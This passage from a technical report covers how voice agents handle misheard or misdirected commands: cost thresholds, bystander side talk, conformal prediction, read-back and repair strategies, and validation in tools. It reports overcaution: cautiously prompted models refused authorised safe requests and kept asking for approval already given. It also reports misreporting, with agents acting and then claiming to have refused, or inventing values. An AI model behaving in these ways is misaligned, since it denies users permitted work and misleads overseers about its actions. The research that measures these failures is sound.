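In the formulas above, p is the probability that the action is right, not the recogniser's confidence. The action is right only if the user was speaking to the agent, had the authority to make the request, and said the words in the transcript, so p can't exceed the probability of the least likely of these conditions.

Suppose each of the three has a probability of 0.95. If they are independent, p is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.86. If they always fail together, p is 0.95, and if no two ever fail together, it is 0.85. All three values are below the 0.97 that the parcel needs, so a recogniser confidence of 0.95 isn't enough to justify the order. Even a perfect recogniser wouldn't be enough if the other two probabilities stayed at 0.95. Checking the speaker's voice only partly establishes authority, because a family member whose voice the agent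 recognises may have no right to spend money from the account.

The same reasoning applies to questions. If nobody is addressing the agent, asking "fifteen or fifty?" interrupts a private conversation. Latif and colleagues calculate that asking is better than staying silent when the probability that someone is addressing the agent exceeds κ/(G + M), or 0.2 with the values above. They recommend a higher threshold because the formula doesn't include the annoyance to bystanders.

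Current audio-native models often fail to distinguish the device owner's commands from a bystander's. Zhang, Hu and Sun (2026), in *Do Audio LLMs Listen Before They Act?*, built the VGBench test, in which the owner of a wearable device starts a conversation and then either the owner or a bystander gives the same command in the same words. None of the six models tested stayed silent for more than 14% of the bystander's commands. Step-Audio-R1.1 chose the right tool for 96% of the owner's commands but ignored only 1% of the bystander's.

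Zhang and colleagues found that training Qwen3-Omni on similar examples helped a lot. The trained model ignored 91.3% of the bystander's commands and still chose the right tool for every command the owner gave from nearby. But the bystander's voice was synthetic, sounded distant and came after a pause, so the model could have relied on any of these cues. It also ignored 60% of the owner's commands that sounded distant. That is correct under the test's rules, but it could frustrate an owner calling from across a room.

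### What the threshold achieves in simulation

Latif and colleagues compared several decision rules in a simulation of 200,000 proposed actions. Someone was addressing the agent in 70% of them, and 40% carried a high penalty for error (C = 10). "Side talk" means speech directed at someone other than the agent.

| Rule | Wrong actions | Wrong high-risk actions | Side talk acted on | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
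| Always act | 58.7% | 58.5% | 100% | 0% |
| Cut-off of 0.8 on transcript confidence | 14.0% | 14.2% | 34.6% | 65.5% |
| Cut-offs on all three conditions, ignoring risk | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.2% | 58.9% |
| Same cut-offs, but confirm every high-risk action | 0.8% | 0.00% | 0.7% | 65.6% |
| Cost-based threshold | 0.8% | 0.01% | 0.6% | 62.0% |

Asking whenever transcript confidence fell below a cut-off led to about as many questions as the best rules, but 14% of outcomes were wrong actions. The cut-off couldn't detect when a clearly spoken command was meant for someone else.

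The cost-based threshold barely differed from confirming every high-risk action, which scored slightly better overall. With only two levels of risk, the two policies are almost the same, and the threshold let fewer than 1% of high-risk requests through without confirmation. The threshold may be more useful with finer levels of risk, but the study didn't test that.

All the safe rules asked the user about roughly six in ten proposed actions, which few people would tolerate from a real assistant. The rate depends heavily on the mix of requests. A more elaborate rule, tuned by computer search, asked 62% of the time, but this fell to 35% when only a tenth of the requests were high-risk. An early attempt to tune a rule for expected utility alone produced an agent that never acted and asked 78% of the time.

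Considering risk also protected against bad confidence scores. When the simulated recogniser was overconfident, the rules that ignored risk took wrong high-risk actions about 7% of the time. The calibrated or tuned rules that considered risk did so at most 0.3% of the time, because they asked before nearly every high-risk action regardless of the score.

The simulation can't show how often any of this happens to real users, because the researchers chose the error rates and how informative each score was.

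### Side talk and misheard words on real recordings

The researchers then tested the rules on WearVox, a collection of recordings made with smart glasses, using the open model Qwen2-Audio as the agent. On its own, the model acted on 41.2% of the side talk. A cut-off on transcript confidence reduced this only to 36.5%. The tuned rule, which also used the model's estimate of whether the speech was directed at it, reduced it to 7.9%. When the model made that estimate from a transcript instead of the audio, it acted on 21.6%.

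The agent also became less helpful. It served 88.4% of valid requests when it acted directly. With the tuned rule, it served 84.6% if every question succeeded and 79.0% if one in five failed. The share of questions that succeed is assumed, because the recordings contain no replies. Rules of this type made the agent ask a question after 25–28% of valid requests and 34–38% of side talk, so it was more likely to interrupt other people's conversations than to question its own user.

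These main results concern commands in side talk that the agent should have ignored, most of which would have been a problem even with a perfect transcript. The evidence on misheard words comes from a separate test, in which the researchers removed one input at a time and retuned the rule so that the agent asked as often as with the full rule. Without the input for an action's risk, wrong high-risk actions rose 65-fold in simulation and fivefold on the recordings. The additional errors on the recordings were mostly misrecognised numbers and names that the agent would have asked about under the full rule. The total number of wrong actions hardly changed, which suggests that the risk input mainly moved questions from low-risk actions to high-risk ones.

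This fivefold difference is the study's most relevant result for preventing transcription errors. It comes from one older open model and two levels of risk, with a lookup table defining which tools counted as risky. The researchers had no voice samples of the WearVox users, so the rule assumed that the speaker was always authorised.

### Waiting before risky actions

An agent can also reduce its uncertainty by listening longer. In principle, it should keep listening while the expected improvement in its decision outweighs the delay. This supports the earlier suggestion to hold back write actions until the user has finished speaking.

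Latif and colleagues simulated two-second requests, 15% of which included a self-correction. An agent that committed to an action as soon as it could acted on the withdrawn words in 38.6% of the high-risk requests that contained a correction. Waiting for the end of the request only before high-risk actions cut the rate to 2.4% and added an average of 0.44 seconds. Waiting before every action prevented no more of these errors and added 1.08 seconds.

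Out of 1,000 high-risk requests, committing early would cause about 58 wrong actions of this kind, and waiting would cause about four. A benefit from waiting is plausible given how often early tool calls went wrong in Full-Duplex-Bench-v3, but the researchers chose when corrections arrived in the simulation. Nobody has yet measured the gain on recorded speech.

### A separate decision step or a careful prompt

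Telling an agent to be careful is the easiest way to make it more cautious. In the WearVox test, the best prompt told the model to reason about who was speaking to whom, but the model still acted on 19.4% of the side talk, more than twice the rate with the tuned rule.

That comparison favours the rule somewhat, because the rule could ask questions, while the prompted model could only act or stay silent. If asking a bystander a question is considered as bad as taking a wrong low-risk action, the rule only ties with the best prompt. The rule outperformed the prompt again when the researchers adjusted it to ask in 15% of recordings instead of 33%, but it then acted on 13.2% of the side talk.

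Prompting can also make an agent refuse work it should do. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gave text agents 120 hazardous requests, which lacked a necessary detail, check or approval, and 24 safe ones with explicit authorisation. It compared agents with no policy, with a cautious prompt, and with a separate program that inspected each tool call before it ran. Each cell shows the share of hazardous requests the agent stopped, followed by the number of safe ones it carried out.

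| Model | No policy | Cautious prompt | Separate check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53%, 19 of 24 | 83%, 1 of 24 | 90%, 22 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62%, 7 of 24 | 76%, 2 of 24 | 90%, 19 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80%, 11 of 24 | 82%, 15 of 24 | 91%, 22 of 24 |

With the cautious prompt, GPT-4o and Claude kept asking for approval that the user had already given. Gemini did not, so a prompt's effect on a model is hard to predict without testing. There were only 24 safe requests, so small differences between models mean little, but a fall from 19 to 1 is too large to dismiss.

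The separate program checks only that the user has approved the order and that every required value is present, so it would miss many transcription errors, such as "fifty" for "fifteen" in an address. A voice agent would also need to give the program the recogniser's uncertainty.

Newer and more capable models don't necessarily solve the problem. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 text models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task but refuse or ask about the other, which differs in a single detail. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both correctly in 59.5% of pairs. On average, models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks they should carry out, but only 59.1% of those they should refuse or ask about. Success on one task in a pair didn't predict success on the other, and models were no more careful when a task would change something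 than when the user only wanted information.

Agents carried out the action and then claimed to have refused in 2.6% of the cases where they should have held back. This is another reason to doubt that an uncertain agent will simply do nothing. Developers have to check an agent's tool calls, rather than its reply, to know whether it held back.

### Better questions, and when to look elsewhere

Other researchers have tried to improve the agent's judgement of when to ask. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, has the model state two numbers at each step: its confidence in the action and its uncertainty about the request. If the second number passes a threshold, the agent asks. On a household-task test in which half the requests lacked a detail, this raised the F1 score for asking at the right times by 73% over a prompt that elicited only one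 number. (F1 rewards an agent for asking when it should and penalises needless questions.)

This approach would miss many misheard words, because a misheard request such as "Send a package to fifty Oak Street" can still look complete. It also depends on a model's stated confidence, which tends to be too high.

Asking more questions doesn't always help. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, added a small model that asks questions on behalf of a customer service agent. Without it, the agent completed 15.4% of tasks. With an untrained version, which asked 4.2 questions per task, the success rate fell to 14.9%. After the model was trained with rewards for questions that revealed the user's goal, it asked 1.3 per task and the rate rose to 17.8%. These differences are small, but they don't support having an agent ask whenever it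 can.

The user often isn't the best source of missing information. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, classified 19,022 steps in simulated customer service tasks and found that 89.1% of the missing information concerned things like account records, company policy and available flights. Their agent considers several interpretations of what the user wants and asks the user if these lead to different actions. If it is still unsure what to do under each interpretation, it checks the records. Its task completion rate was 4.57 percentage points higher than that of the best earlier method, and it took fewer steps.

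The same method could work for a misheard number, since the recogniser's alternatives, "fifty" and "fifteen", would lead to different orders. The agent would ask the caller which was right, unless their saved addresses already showed it. No study cited here has tried this with speech. The 89.1% figure also comes from typed conversations, which have no transcription errors, so a voice agent would probably need the user's help more often.

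### A guaranteed success rate

Thresholds based on the consequences of errors need well-calibrated probabilities. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, can set a threshold even when the probabilities are poorly calibrated. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses it in KnowNo, a system for robots that follow spoken-style instructions such as "place the bowl in the microwave" when there are two bowls on the counter.

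For the parcel, the method would work as follows:

1. The developer collects past requests with known correct actions, say 99 of them, and chooses a target success rate, say 90%.
2. For each request, the model lists the possible actions and gives each a probability. The developer records 1 minus the probability of the correct action, so a high number means the model did badly.
3. The developer sorts these numbers from lowest to highest and takes the 90th. Suppose it is 0.7.
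4. For a new request, the agent keeps every action with a probability of at least 1 − 0.7, or 0.3.
5. If one action remains, the agent carries it out. Otherwise, it asks.

If the speech recognizer gives "fifty" a probability of 0.52 and "fifteen" 0.48, both remain as candidates and the agent asks the user which is right. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, only "fifty" remains and the agent orders the delivery.

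On average, the set of actions the agent keeps will include the correct one at least 90% of the time. This guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, but the agent then has to ask more often. Ren and colleagues report that KnowNo needed 10–24% less human help than the methods they compared it with. They also adapt the method to tasks with several steps. They use 400 past examples and a stricter calculation so that the developer can keep the same threshold for new requests.

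The guarantee assumes that new requests resemble past ones, which may easily be untrue for a voice agent. If the developer collected the examples in a quiet office, the 90% rate doesn't apply to callers on a busy street. Even when the overall mix of callers stays the same, the rate is an average, so an agent could succeed on 95% of most callers' requests but only 50% of requests from a small group with an unfamiliar accent.

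KnowNo also assumes that the person's answer is accurate. Its proof allows for failures only when the correct action is missing from the list. If a voice agent asks about 40% of requests and mishears one answer in ten, up to four more requests in every hundred go wrong, so a guaranteed success rate of 90% could fall to 86%.

A success rate also doesn't measure how serious each failure is. The 10% of requests that go wrong could be for forecasts or for parcel deliveries, where a mistake is more serious. A developer could set a higher target for deliveries, but would need enough past examples of both kinds of request and would still have to decide how much higher to set it.

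### Who sets the costs

None of these methods determines how bad a wrong action would be. Paek and Horvitz suggest finding out from users, by experiment or by asking them directly. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian point out that the decision about which actions need approval is often commercial, legal or operational. They argue that it belongs in explicit settings outside the model, where people can inspect it. The controller in *Agents' Last Doubt* uses penalties for interaction and serious errors that its designers fixed in advance.

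The cost-based threshold at least makes the choice easier to discuss, because only the ratio between the costs matters. With the parcel figures above, (G + C)/κ is about 37, so the company accepts up to about 37 unnecessary questions to prevent one wrong delivery. A manager or customer can judge whether that seems reasonable without putting a price on a question or a wrong delivery.

The company and the customer may well disagree about C. Suppose the company counts only its refund for a lost parcel and sets C at 1, while the customer, who needs the parcel to arrive on time, would set it at 10. At p = 0.9, the company's agent places the order, but the customer would have preferred to be asked. The company also pays for the time each question adds to a call, so it has another reason to prefer fewer questions.

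In an emergency, failing to act can do more harm than acting by mistake. If the harm of a needless ambulance call is set at 10 and the harm of failing to make a necessary one at 20, with the other figures unchanged and one question in five failing, the confidence threshold for calling without asking falls from 0.95 to 0.59. A watch that picks up "call an ambulance" through heavy noise should then probably make the call, but it should ask before sending a parcel on equally poor evidence. A single threshold for the whole device would get at least one of these decisions wrong.

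## Confirming and repairing what was heard

An agent that decides to check an address it may have misheard must also choose what to ask. "Fifty Oak Street, is that right?" and "Could you spell the street?" take different amounts of the caller's time and catch different errors. To complete the repair, the agent must then recognise the answer correctly and replace the old value with the new one.

### How people check that they have understood each other

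*Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) describes how people confirm understanding in ordinary conversation. One person presents something, and the other gives evidence of having understood it. This process, called grounding, is complete only when both people believe that the listener has understood well enough for their current purpose. For example, people need a more exact idea of where somebody lives to make a delivery than to gossip.

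Besides watching for signs of trouble, people look for positive evidence that they were understood, such as "uh huh", steady attention or a reply that fits what they said. Relying on a fitting reply is risky when the listener is a voice agent. If the user says "send a package to fifteen Oak Street" and the agent asks "What day should it arrive?", the question fits, but the agent would have asked the same thing if it had transcribed "fifty".

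People use stricter methods for exact details: they break long ones into instalments, spell names and repeat what they heard word for word. In a set of calls to British directory enquiries, customers repeated the operator's number back more than 70% of the time. In another recorded conversation, a man gives his address as 49 Skipton Place and the listener repeats "Forty-one". He answers "Nine, nine", the listener says "Forty-nine, Skipton Place", and they move on to the postal district. He could correct the error in two words because the listener's repetition had shown him which part was wrong.

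Clark and Brennan explain this economy by a principle of least collaborative effort, under which people try to keep down the total work that speaker and listener do together. "Pardon?" is easy for the listener to say but makes the speaker repeat everything. The method that takes the least effort also depends on the medium. On the phone, people can't see each other nod or point, and speech fades at once, whereas an address on a screen stays visible for checking. But showing people the recognised text did not prevent harm in the medical study by Bickmore and colleagues.

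### Six ways to check one address

Suppose the user said "fifteen" and the agent has "fifty".

| Method | What the agent says | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit confirmation | "Fifty Oak Street, is that right?" | One extra exchange, even when the number is right | The user says yes without listening |
| Implicit confirmation | "Fifty Oak Street. What day should it arrive?" | A few words | The user answers the question and lets the address pass |
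| Read-back | "I have five-zero, Oak Street, O-A-K." | Grows with the length of the value | The user misses one wrong character |
| Spelling | "Please give me the number digit by digit and spell the street." | Several seconds and some patience | The recogniser confuses rhyming letters, or the user ignores the request |
| Two alternatives | "Is that one-five or five-zero?" | One short exchange | The right number is neither |
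| One word again | "What was the house number?" | One short exchange | The recogniser makes the same mistake again |

Agents often combine these methods, for example by reading a value back and then asking for a yes. No study cited here compares all six on the same callers. *System and User Strategies to Repair Conversational Breakdowns of Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Alghamdi, Halvey and Nicol, 2024) reviews the research on repair and finds that it covers some strategies much better than others.

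Asking the user to choose between two possible transcriptions seems underused. The agent needs the recogniser's second choice to do this, and many commercial interfaces don't supply it. But the question is short, and a user who says "yes" to everything can't answer it by accident.

Implicit confirmation burdens the user least when the agent is right, so the MERCURY flight reservation system used it by default. *Error Detection and Recovery in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Filisko and Seneff, 2004) reproduces a call that shows its weakness. A caller hesitated after "I would like to", and the recogniser transcribed the hesitation as "Atlanta". MERCURY replied "Okay from Hartford to Atlanta" and asked for the date, which she gave. It named Atlanta twice more while she supplied a time and turned down a flight. She didn't correct the city until the system invited her to change something, when she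 entered "Orlando". Filisko and Seneff suggest that she thought she had to answer each question as it came, or that she wasn't paying attention.

In another call, MERCURY transcribed the user's correction correctly but put it in the wrong field. The user had asked to fly to Austin, but the recogniser transcribed this as "Boston", which was already his departure city, and MERCURY reported that there were no flights from Boston to Boston. He answered "Austin, Texas", which was recognised correctly, but the software took Austin as the new departure city and looked for flights from Austin to Boston.

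### Getting a name by spelling it

When a caller repeated or changed a city two turns in a row, MERCURY stopped accepting speech and asked the caller to spell the city on the telephone keypad. Filisko and Seneff counted 172 of these requests. Callers attempted an entry in 88 cases, let the system time out in 50, and hung up in 34. Of the 88 entries, 61 were valid city or airport names, so about 35% of the requests produced a usable answer.

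Spelling aloud seemed more natural. MERCURY's successor asked callers to say a city and then spell it, as in "Bel Air, B E L A I R". The software compared the letters with the remaining alternatives from the earlier transcript, then with a list of 20,000 cities, which can rule out most wrong spellings. *Developing City Name Acquisition Strategies in Spoken Dialogue Systems Via User Simulation* (Filisko and Seneff, 2005) reports that this method identified nearly 90% of city names when a speech synthesiser was used in place of human callers.

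The synthetic caller always complied with requests to spell and never misspelled anything. When Filisko and Seneff used the method in a public weather service for four days, it helped some calls succeed, but people commonly ignored the request and repeated their last sentence. The researchers then ran the ordinary recogniser and the spelling recogniser side by side so the system could use either kind of answer. A current language model can accept both without a special setup, though it still needs an accurate transcript of the letters.

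### Recovering when the system understood nothing

Bohus and Rudnicky (2005), in *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That!*, distinguish a misunderstanding, in which the system gets the wrong meaning (such as "fifty" for "fifteen"), from a non-understanding, in which it gets none. They studied both in 449 calls that 46 people made to RoomLine, a telephone system for booking conference rooms. Misunderstandings weighed 2.24 times as heavily against completing the task as non-understandings did, which fits the distinction between silent and visible failures in tool calls.

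Their main experiment concerned non-understandings. For one group of callers, RoomLine picked at random among ten responses. The researchers then checked whether it correctly understood the caller's next turn. These are six of the ten:

| RoomLine's response | Next turn understood |
|---|---|
| Moved on to a different question | 64.4% |
| Explained the situation and what the caller could say | 58.5% |
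| Repeated its own question | 49.2% |
| Asked the caller to rephrase | 48.6% |
| Asked the caller to repeat | 33.7% |
| Stayed silent | 31.2% |

Asking people to repeat themselves was among the worst ways to recover from an error. One reason is that an error makes another more likely in the next turn, because annoyed speakers change the way they talk and whatever caused the first error is usually still present. The most successful method was to drop the question and move on, but this was partly due to the scoring. If RoomLine failed to recognize whether the caller wanted a small or a large room, it could start suggesting rooms instead. It counted as recovered once it recognized the reply to a suggestion, even though it never got the size. This method doesn't work when the agent needs the missing detail to complete the task, such as the house number for a delivery.

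RoomLine rejected utterances with low confidence scores to avoid misunderstandings, but it had interpreted about 40% of the rejected utterances correctly. It also couldn't process many ordinary corrections, such as "You got the wrong day!" Language models should handle such corrections far better, so that problem has probably shrunk.

In *Exploring Human Error Handling Strategies* (2003), Skantze tested how people handle speech recognition errors. Eight operators guided eight users around a simulated campus. The operators couldn't hear the users and saw only the recogniser's transcript, with doubtful words in paler grey. The recogniser's word error rate was about 42%, but the operators seldom acted on a wrong meaning, and the pairs solved 80% of their tasks within ten minutes.

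When a transcript made no sense, the operators were about equally likely to carry on with the directions, say that they hadn't understood, or ask a question about the task, such as "Can you see a restaurant sign?" Only the task question led to better understanding of the user's next utterance. Users thought they had done worse the more often an operator said they hadn't understood, but the actual number of non-understandings had no such effect.

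Skantze concluded that systems should ask useful questions instead of announcing that they failed to understand. This works for finding someone on a map, because an answer about a restaurant sign also reveals where the person is. But asking about another detail of an order, such as the delivery day, doesn't reveal whether the house number is 15 or 50. After the experiment, users generally said that the operators had almost always understood them, which was untrue. Though pleasant in a walking tour, that false impression is dangerous before a payment because it gives the user no reason to check what was heard.

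### Current agents on single values

*τ-Elicitation* (Ray and Barres, September 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on current agents. Each of its 200 tasks is a short call in which the agent must obtain a missing database entry, such as a surname, a medication or an email address, and store it exactly. The low scores reported earlier for invented names and medications come from this test. Each task was run under three sets of conditions: ordinary ones, heavy noise with a poor connection, and interruptions with restarts.

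The simulated caller was more helpful than most real callers. It gave the value when asked, spelled accurately, and corrected any wrong read-back. It also received the agent's words without speech recognition, so it couldn't mishear them. A text agent completed all 200 tasks, which rules out confusion about the tasks.

Four voice configurations took the test, two of them the same OpenAI model with different amounts of reasoning. Their instructions demanded an exact record and suggested checking letter by letter when unsure, but left the agent to decide when and how. Ray and Barres report what happened to the first value each agent wrote down for three of them:

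| | GPT-Realtime-2, most reasoning | Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First value wrong | 69% | 65% | 42% |
| Wrong values the agent checked | 66% | 64% | 94% |
| Right values the agent checked | 50% | 50% | 96% |
| Checked errors that ended correct | 27% | 37% | 24% |

Out of 100 values, GPT-Realtime-2 got 69 wrong at first, checked about 46 of those and repaired about 12. It and Gemini checked wrong values more often than right ones, so they could partly detect their own errors. Grok checked almost every value. It had the best overall results, but mostly because it made fewer initial errors.

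The most worrying result is in the last row of the table. Agents failed to repair at least 63% of the errors they checked, even though the caller always noticed a wrong read-back and said so. Ray and Barres found that agents often insisted on the wrong value or made up a new one. Among 347 values that were wrong at first, 10% ended correct without any check, 26% after a read-back alone, 24% after a spelling request alone, and only 35% after both. The agents chose when to check, so the differences may partly reflect which values they checked.

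### A fixed procedure

Ray and Barres then repeated every call with stricter instructions. The agent had to ask for the value, have it spelled or read it back, get the caller's confirmation, and make any correction before submitting it. The test totaled 4,800 calls across both sets of instructions.

The share of tasks an agent completed in all three conditions rose by 14 to 31 percentage points, from between 14% and 41% to between 37% and 54%. In ordinary conditions alone, success rose by 15 to 37 points. Each call took 21 to 28 seconds longer. Dividing the added time by the added successes gives roughly one to three minutes of conversation for each additional correct value. That much time is reasonable for getting a parcel's address right but far too long for a weather forecast.

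Agents seem better at following a checking procedure than at deciding when they need one. More reasoning did not clearly help. With the procedure, the OpenAI model completed 45.5% of tasks in all three conditions at its lowest reasoning setting and 38.5% at its highest. The procedure helped slightly more with difficult values, such as rare names and long codes, than with easy ones, but agents still got 29% of the difficult values wrong in ordinary conditions.

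Each agent's success rate was 15 to 28 points lower with the synthetic voice it handled worst than with the one it handled best, yet no agent checked more often with its worst voice. An agent that decides for itself when to check may therefore fail to protect the people it mishears most. A fixed procedure at least gives everyone the same checks.

Whether a given task succeeds also depends largely on chance. In ordinary conditions, the OpenAI model with the most reasoning and the fixed procedure completed 74.5%, 75.5% and 77.0% of the 200 tasks in three runs, but it completed only 103 of them (51.5%) in all three.

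These results don't cover OpenAI's newer GPT-Live-1, and both researchers work for companies in the field. A bigger limitation is probably that the speakers were synthetic and cooperated perfectly. Real callers lose patience, misspell and miss errors in read-backs, so the procedure may help them less.

### Several values in one call

Most real requests need more than one detail. In calls that required three values, agents using the fixed procedure got 75% of the values right but completed only 53% of the calls, because a call fails if any value is wrong. If errors were independent, the completion rate would be about 42% (0.75³). The actual rate is higher, which suggests that errors cluster in particular calls.

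Ray and Barres also tried checking each value as soon as the agent submitted it and letting the agent retry if it was wrong. In the calls with two or three values, completion rose from 64% to 82%, and the share of correct values rose from 78% to 86%. They can't separate the effect of the check from that of the second attempt, and they call this part of the study preliminary.

An agent can check a value only if it has something to compare it with. A clinic's agent can compare a date of birth with the patient's record, and a pharmacy's can reject a medication that doesn't exist, but a new delivery address has no earlier record to match. Validation with retry is therefore most useful for identifying existing customers and least useful for new information, which the agent has to confirm explicitly with the user.

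### Asking for only the doubtful words

Repeating a long request in full is tedious and gives the recogniser a chance to get other words wrong. In the October 2026 paper cited earlier, Parashar and colleagues built PARDON, a system that asks for only the part that needs repeating.

PARDON predicts whether hearing a word again in better conditions would change its transcription, whereas most confidence estimators predict whether the word is wrong. Repetition can't fix some errors, such as "their" transcribed as "there". The researchers trained the predictor on the paired transcripts described earlier, from distant and close microphones, because a clear repetition would probably have helped wherever the close recording produced different words.

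During a live conversation, the system works as follows:

1. After each piece of a word, a small network reads the recogniser's internal numbers and estimates e, the probability that a repetition would correct an error there.
2. It also estimates d, the probability that such an error is a gap with missing words, and ℓ, how many words are missing. It can do this because it examines the stretches of sound that the recogniser passed over without writing anything.
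3. It combines these into the number of errors that a repetition should fix: e × [(1 − d) + d × ℓ]. With e = 0.6, d = 0.5 and ℓ = 3, the result is 1.2.
4. It groups neighbouring words and asks about a group if the expected gain outweighs the cost of interrupting and of repeating those words.
5. It quotes the words on either side, as in "I didn't catch what you said between 'to' and 'Oak'. Could you repeat it?"
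6. A language model puts the answer into the gap and may not alter the rest of the transcript.

Unlike ordinary confidence scores, the estimate of missing words could in principle reveal a lost "don't" before "cancel my order".

Parashar and colleagues tested PARDON on two collections of meetings and two of dinner parties. They set the threshold so that a clear repetition would correct 70% of the word pieces it flagged. PARDON then found 32.5% and 39.4% of all the correctable pieces in the meetings, and 49.4% and 10.0% in the dinner parties. Its largest relative lead over the best competing method was 52% (39.4% against 25.9%). The 10.0% came from a predictor trained on less than an hour of speech, and one trained on the larger dinner-party collection reached 24.4%. So with a fairly strict limit on false alarms, PARDON missed at least half of the errors that repetition could have fixed.

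Repetition reduced WER by up to 24% relative. In one set of meetings, it cut WER from about 30% to about 23%, a relative reduction of 23%. That result used a synthetic voice for the repeated words. With the close microphone's recording of the original words, the reduction fell to 16%, because those recordings also contained hesitations and other people's voices. For comparison, having a language model correct the transcript from an N-best list, with no interruptions, reduced errors by 6%.

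The 23% reduction required frequent interruptions. The researchers counted each interruption as one unit and each repeated word as a twentieth, and the system used about six units per minute. If people repeated four words each time, that would be five interruptions a minute. That is too many for a meeting, but a spoken command lasts a few seconds and might need only one question.

PARDON has been tested only with simulated replies, which contained exactly the missing words. Real users may paraphrase or answer "No, I said fifteen". Someone on a noisy street may also be unable to improve the audio, except by moving the phone closer. PARDON also counts all words equally, so it would interrupt for a doubtful "the" as readily as for a doubtful house number. An agent would need to combine PARDON with an estimate of which words affect the tool call.

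### Why a confirmed value can still be wrong

Any spoken confirmation passes through the same recogniser as the original request. The recogniser can mishear the user's "no", or, as in the Portland case, hear "right" in speech that wasn't an answer. It may also mishear a correction, turning "No, fifteen" into "No, fifty". Short replies also triggered many of the silences in EVA-Bench.

Suppose an agent has the wrong address in 10 of every 100 orders and asks users to confirm every address. If users always notice errors but the agent mishears one "no" in 20 as a "yes", about one order in 200 goes through with the wrong address. If users instead approve three in ten of the wrong addresses, at least three orders in 100 do. Inattentive users can therefore let through more wrong orders than misheard answers do, at least when a yes-or-no answer is easy to hear.

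Habit probably makes inattention worse. If an agent asks about every order and is right 97% of the time, the correct answer is yes about 32 times for every time it is no. After that much repetition, many people will say yes before the question ends. This is a reason to save explicit confirmation for doubtful or high-stakes actions, but no experiment cited here measures how often users of voice agents approve a wrong value. The simulated callers in τ-Elicitation never approved one.

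Pilots repeat instructions back to air traffic controllers, and hospital staff repeat spoken orders back to the person who gave them, so that the original speaker can catch errors. Error rates from these fields could help show what read-back can achieve, but they would probably overstate how well it works for voice agents, because a customer ordering a parcel isn't trained to listen for mistakes. No study cited here reports those rates.

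Sometimes the user listens carefully and still can't hear the mistake. If the recogniser mistook the user's "fifteen" for "fifty", the synthesiser's "fifty" can sound like "fifteen" over a poor line. Ray and Barres used another model to score the agents' speech and found a clear defect, such as a clipped or mispronounced word, in 2.1% to 4.1% of utterances. Reading numbers digit by digit should help, since "five-zero" and "one-five" sound quite different.

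An agent should treat a "yes" to a confirmation question as evidence rather than proof. In *Constructing Accurate Beliefs in Spoken Dialog Systems*, Bohus and Rudnicky (2005) trained a model on past conversations to adjust the system's confidence in a value after the user responds to a confirmation question. The model did significantly better than the simple rules that most systems used at the time.

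Explicit confirmation is a good final check on a value that is probably right. Suppose the agent hears "yes" after 95% of right addresses and 20% of wrong ones. A "yes" then raises a probability of 0.9 for "fifty" to 0.98, enough to pass the 0.97 threshold for sending a parcel, but raises a probability of 0.52 only to 0.84. When "fifty" and "fifteen" are almost equally likely, the agent would do better to ask "one-five or five-zero?" and then confirm the answer before it places the order.

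## Limits on what a spoken command can do

A spoken confirmation helps only if the agent asks for one, and it may not ask when it is confident in the wrong number. Other safeguards are in the software that receives the tool call, so they work regardless of how confident the agent is. Suppose again that a user wants a delivery to fifteen Oak Street and the agent confidently calls `create_delivery(address="50 Oak Street")`.

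### Checking the value

The delivery company can compare the address with the ones this customer has used before. If the customer's only previous address on Oak Street is number 15, an order to number 50 looks suspicious, and the company can hold it until the customer confirms the address. This catches more errors than checking that the address exists, but it can't help when the customer orders to a new address.

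Companies that issue their own codes can add a check digit to catch errors. In a simple version, the last digit of an order number is the last digit of the sum of the others. The digits 4, 7 and 2 add up to 13, so the full number is 4723. If the recogniser writes 4123, the first three digits add up to 7, which doesn't match the final 3, and the software rejects the code. The check catches any single wrong digit, but it misses a swap among the first three, as in 7423, which is one reason payment cards use a more elaborate formula. House numbers, dates and amounts have no check digit.

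Software can also restrict an argument's type and range. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to other software. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's developer kits. The July specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), requires every server (the program that offers the tools) to validate all inputs. Each tool has a schema, in which a designer can specify that a house number is a whole number from 1 to 200. That schema would reject "fifty hundred" but accept 50. If a user said 22, a thermostat limited to 16–26 degrees would reject a transcription of 32 but accept 25.

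A limit is still useful because it caps the damage from the errors it lets through. If a bank allows voice payments of up to $100, mishearing "fifteen dollars" as "fifty" costs the customer $35, and no single error can cost more than $100.

When a tool rejects a call, the MCP specification recommends passing the validation error back to the language model so that it can correct the call and try again. This works well for a badly formatted date but could be risky for a misheard one. Suppose it is 20 June, a caller asks for the thirtieth and the agent transcribes this as "the thirteenth". The tool returns an error saying that the date must be in the future, and the model might try 13 July without checking with the caller. The wrong date would then be accepted with no error to reveal the mistake. The specification also offers a better option, in which the server pauses the call and requests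 the missing information from the user. In its example the request is a form, so a voice agent would have to read the question aloud or send it to a screen.

A stricter design lets the agent choose only from a fixed list, such as the customer's saved addresses. This rules out a misheard address like number 50 if it isn't on the list, but it can also lead the agent to choose a saved address when the customer wants a new one.

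### Blocking an action in a dangerous state

An interlock blocks a command based on the circumstances, regardless of its wording, as Lynk & Co's headlight fix does. Interlocks protect only against dangers that a designer has foreseen and that the machine can detect. A car can measure its own speed, but an interlock can't help a delivery company when nothing about its vans or warehouse makes number 50 more dangerous than number 15. An interlock should also block only the dangerous action. It should prevent a command from turning a car's headlights off on a dark road, but never prevent one from turning them on. The Z20 failed to turn its headlights on when its owner asked.

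### Requiring a screen or a button

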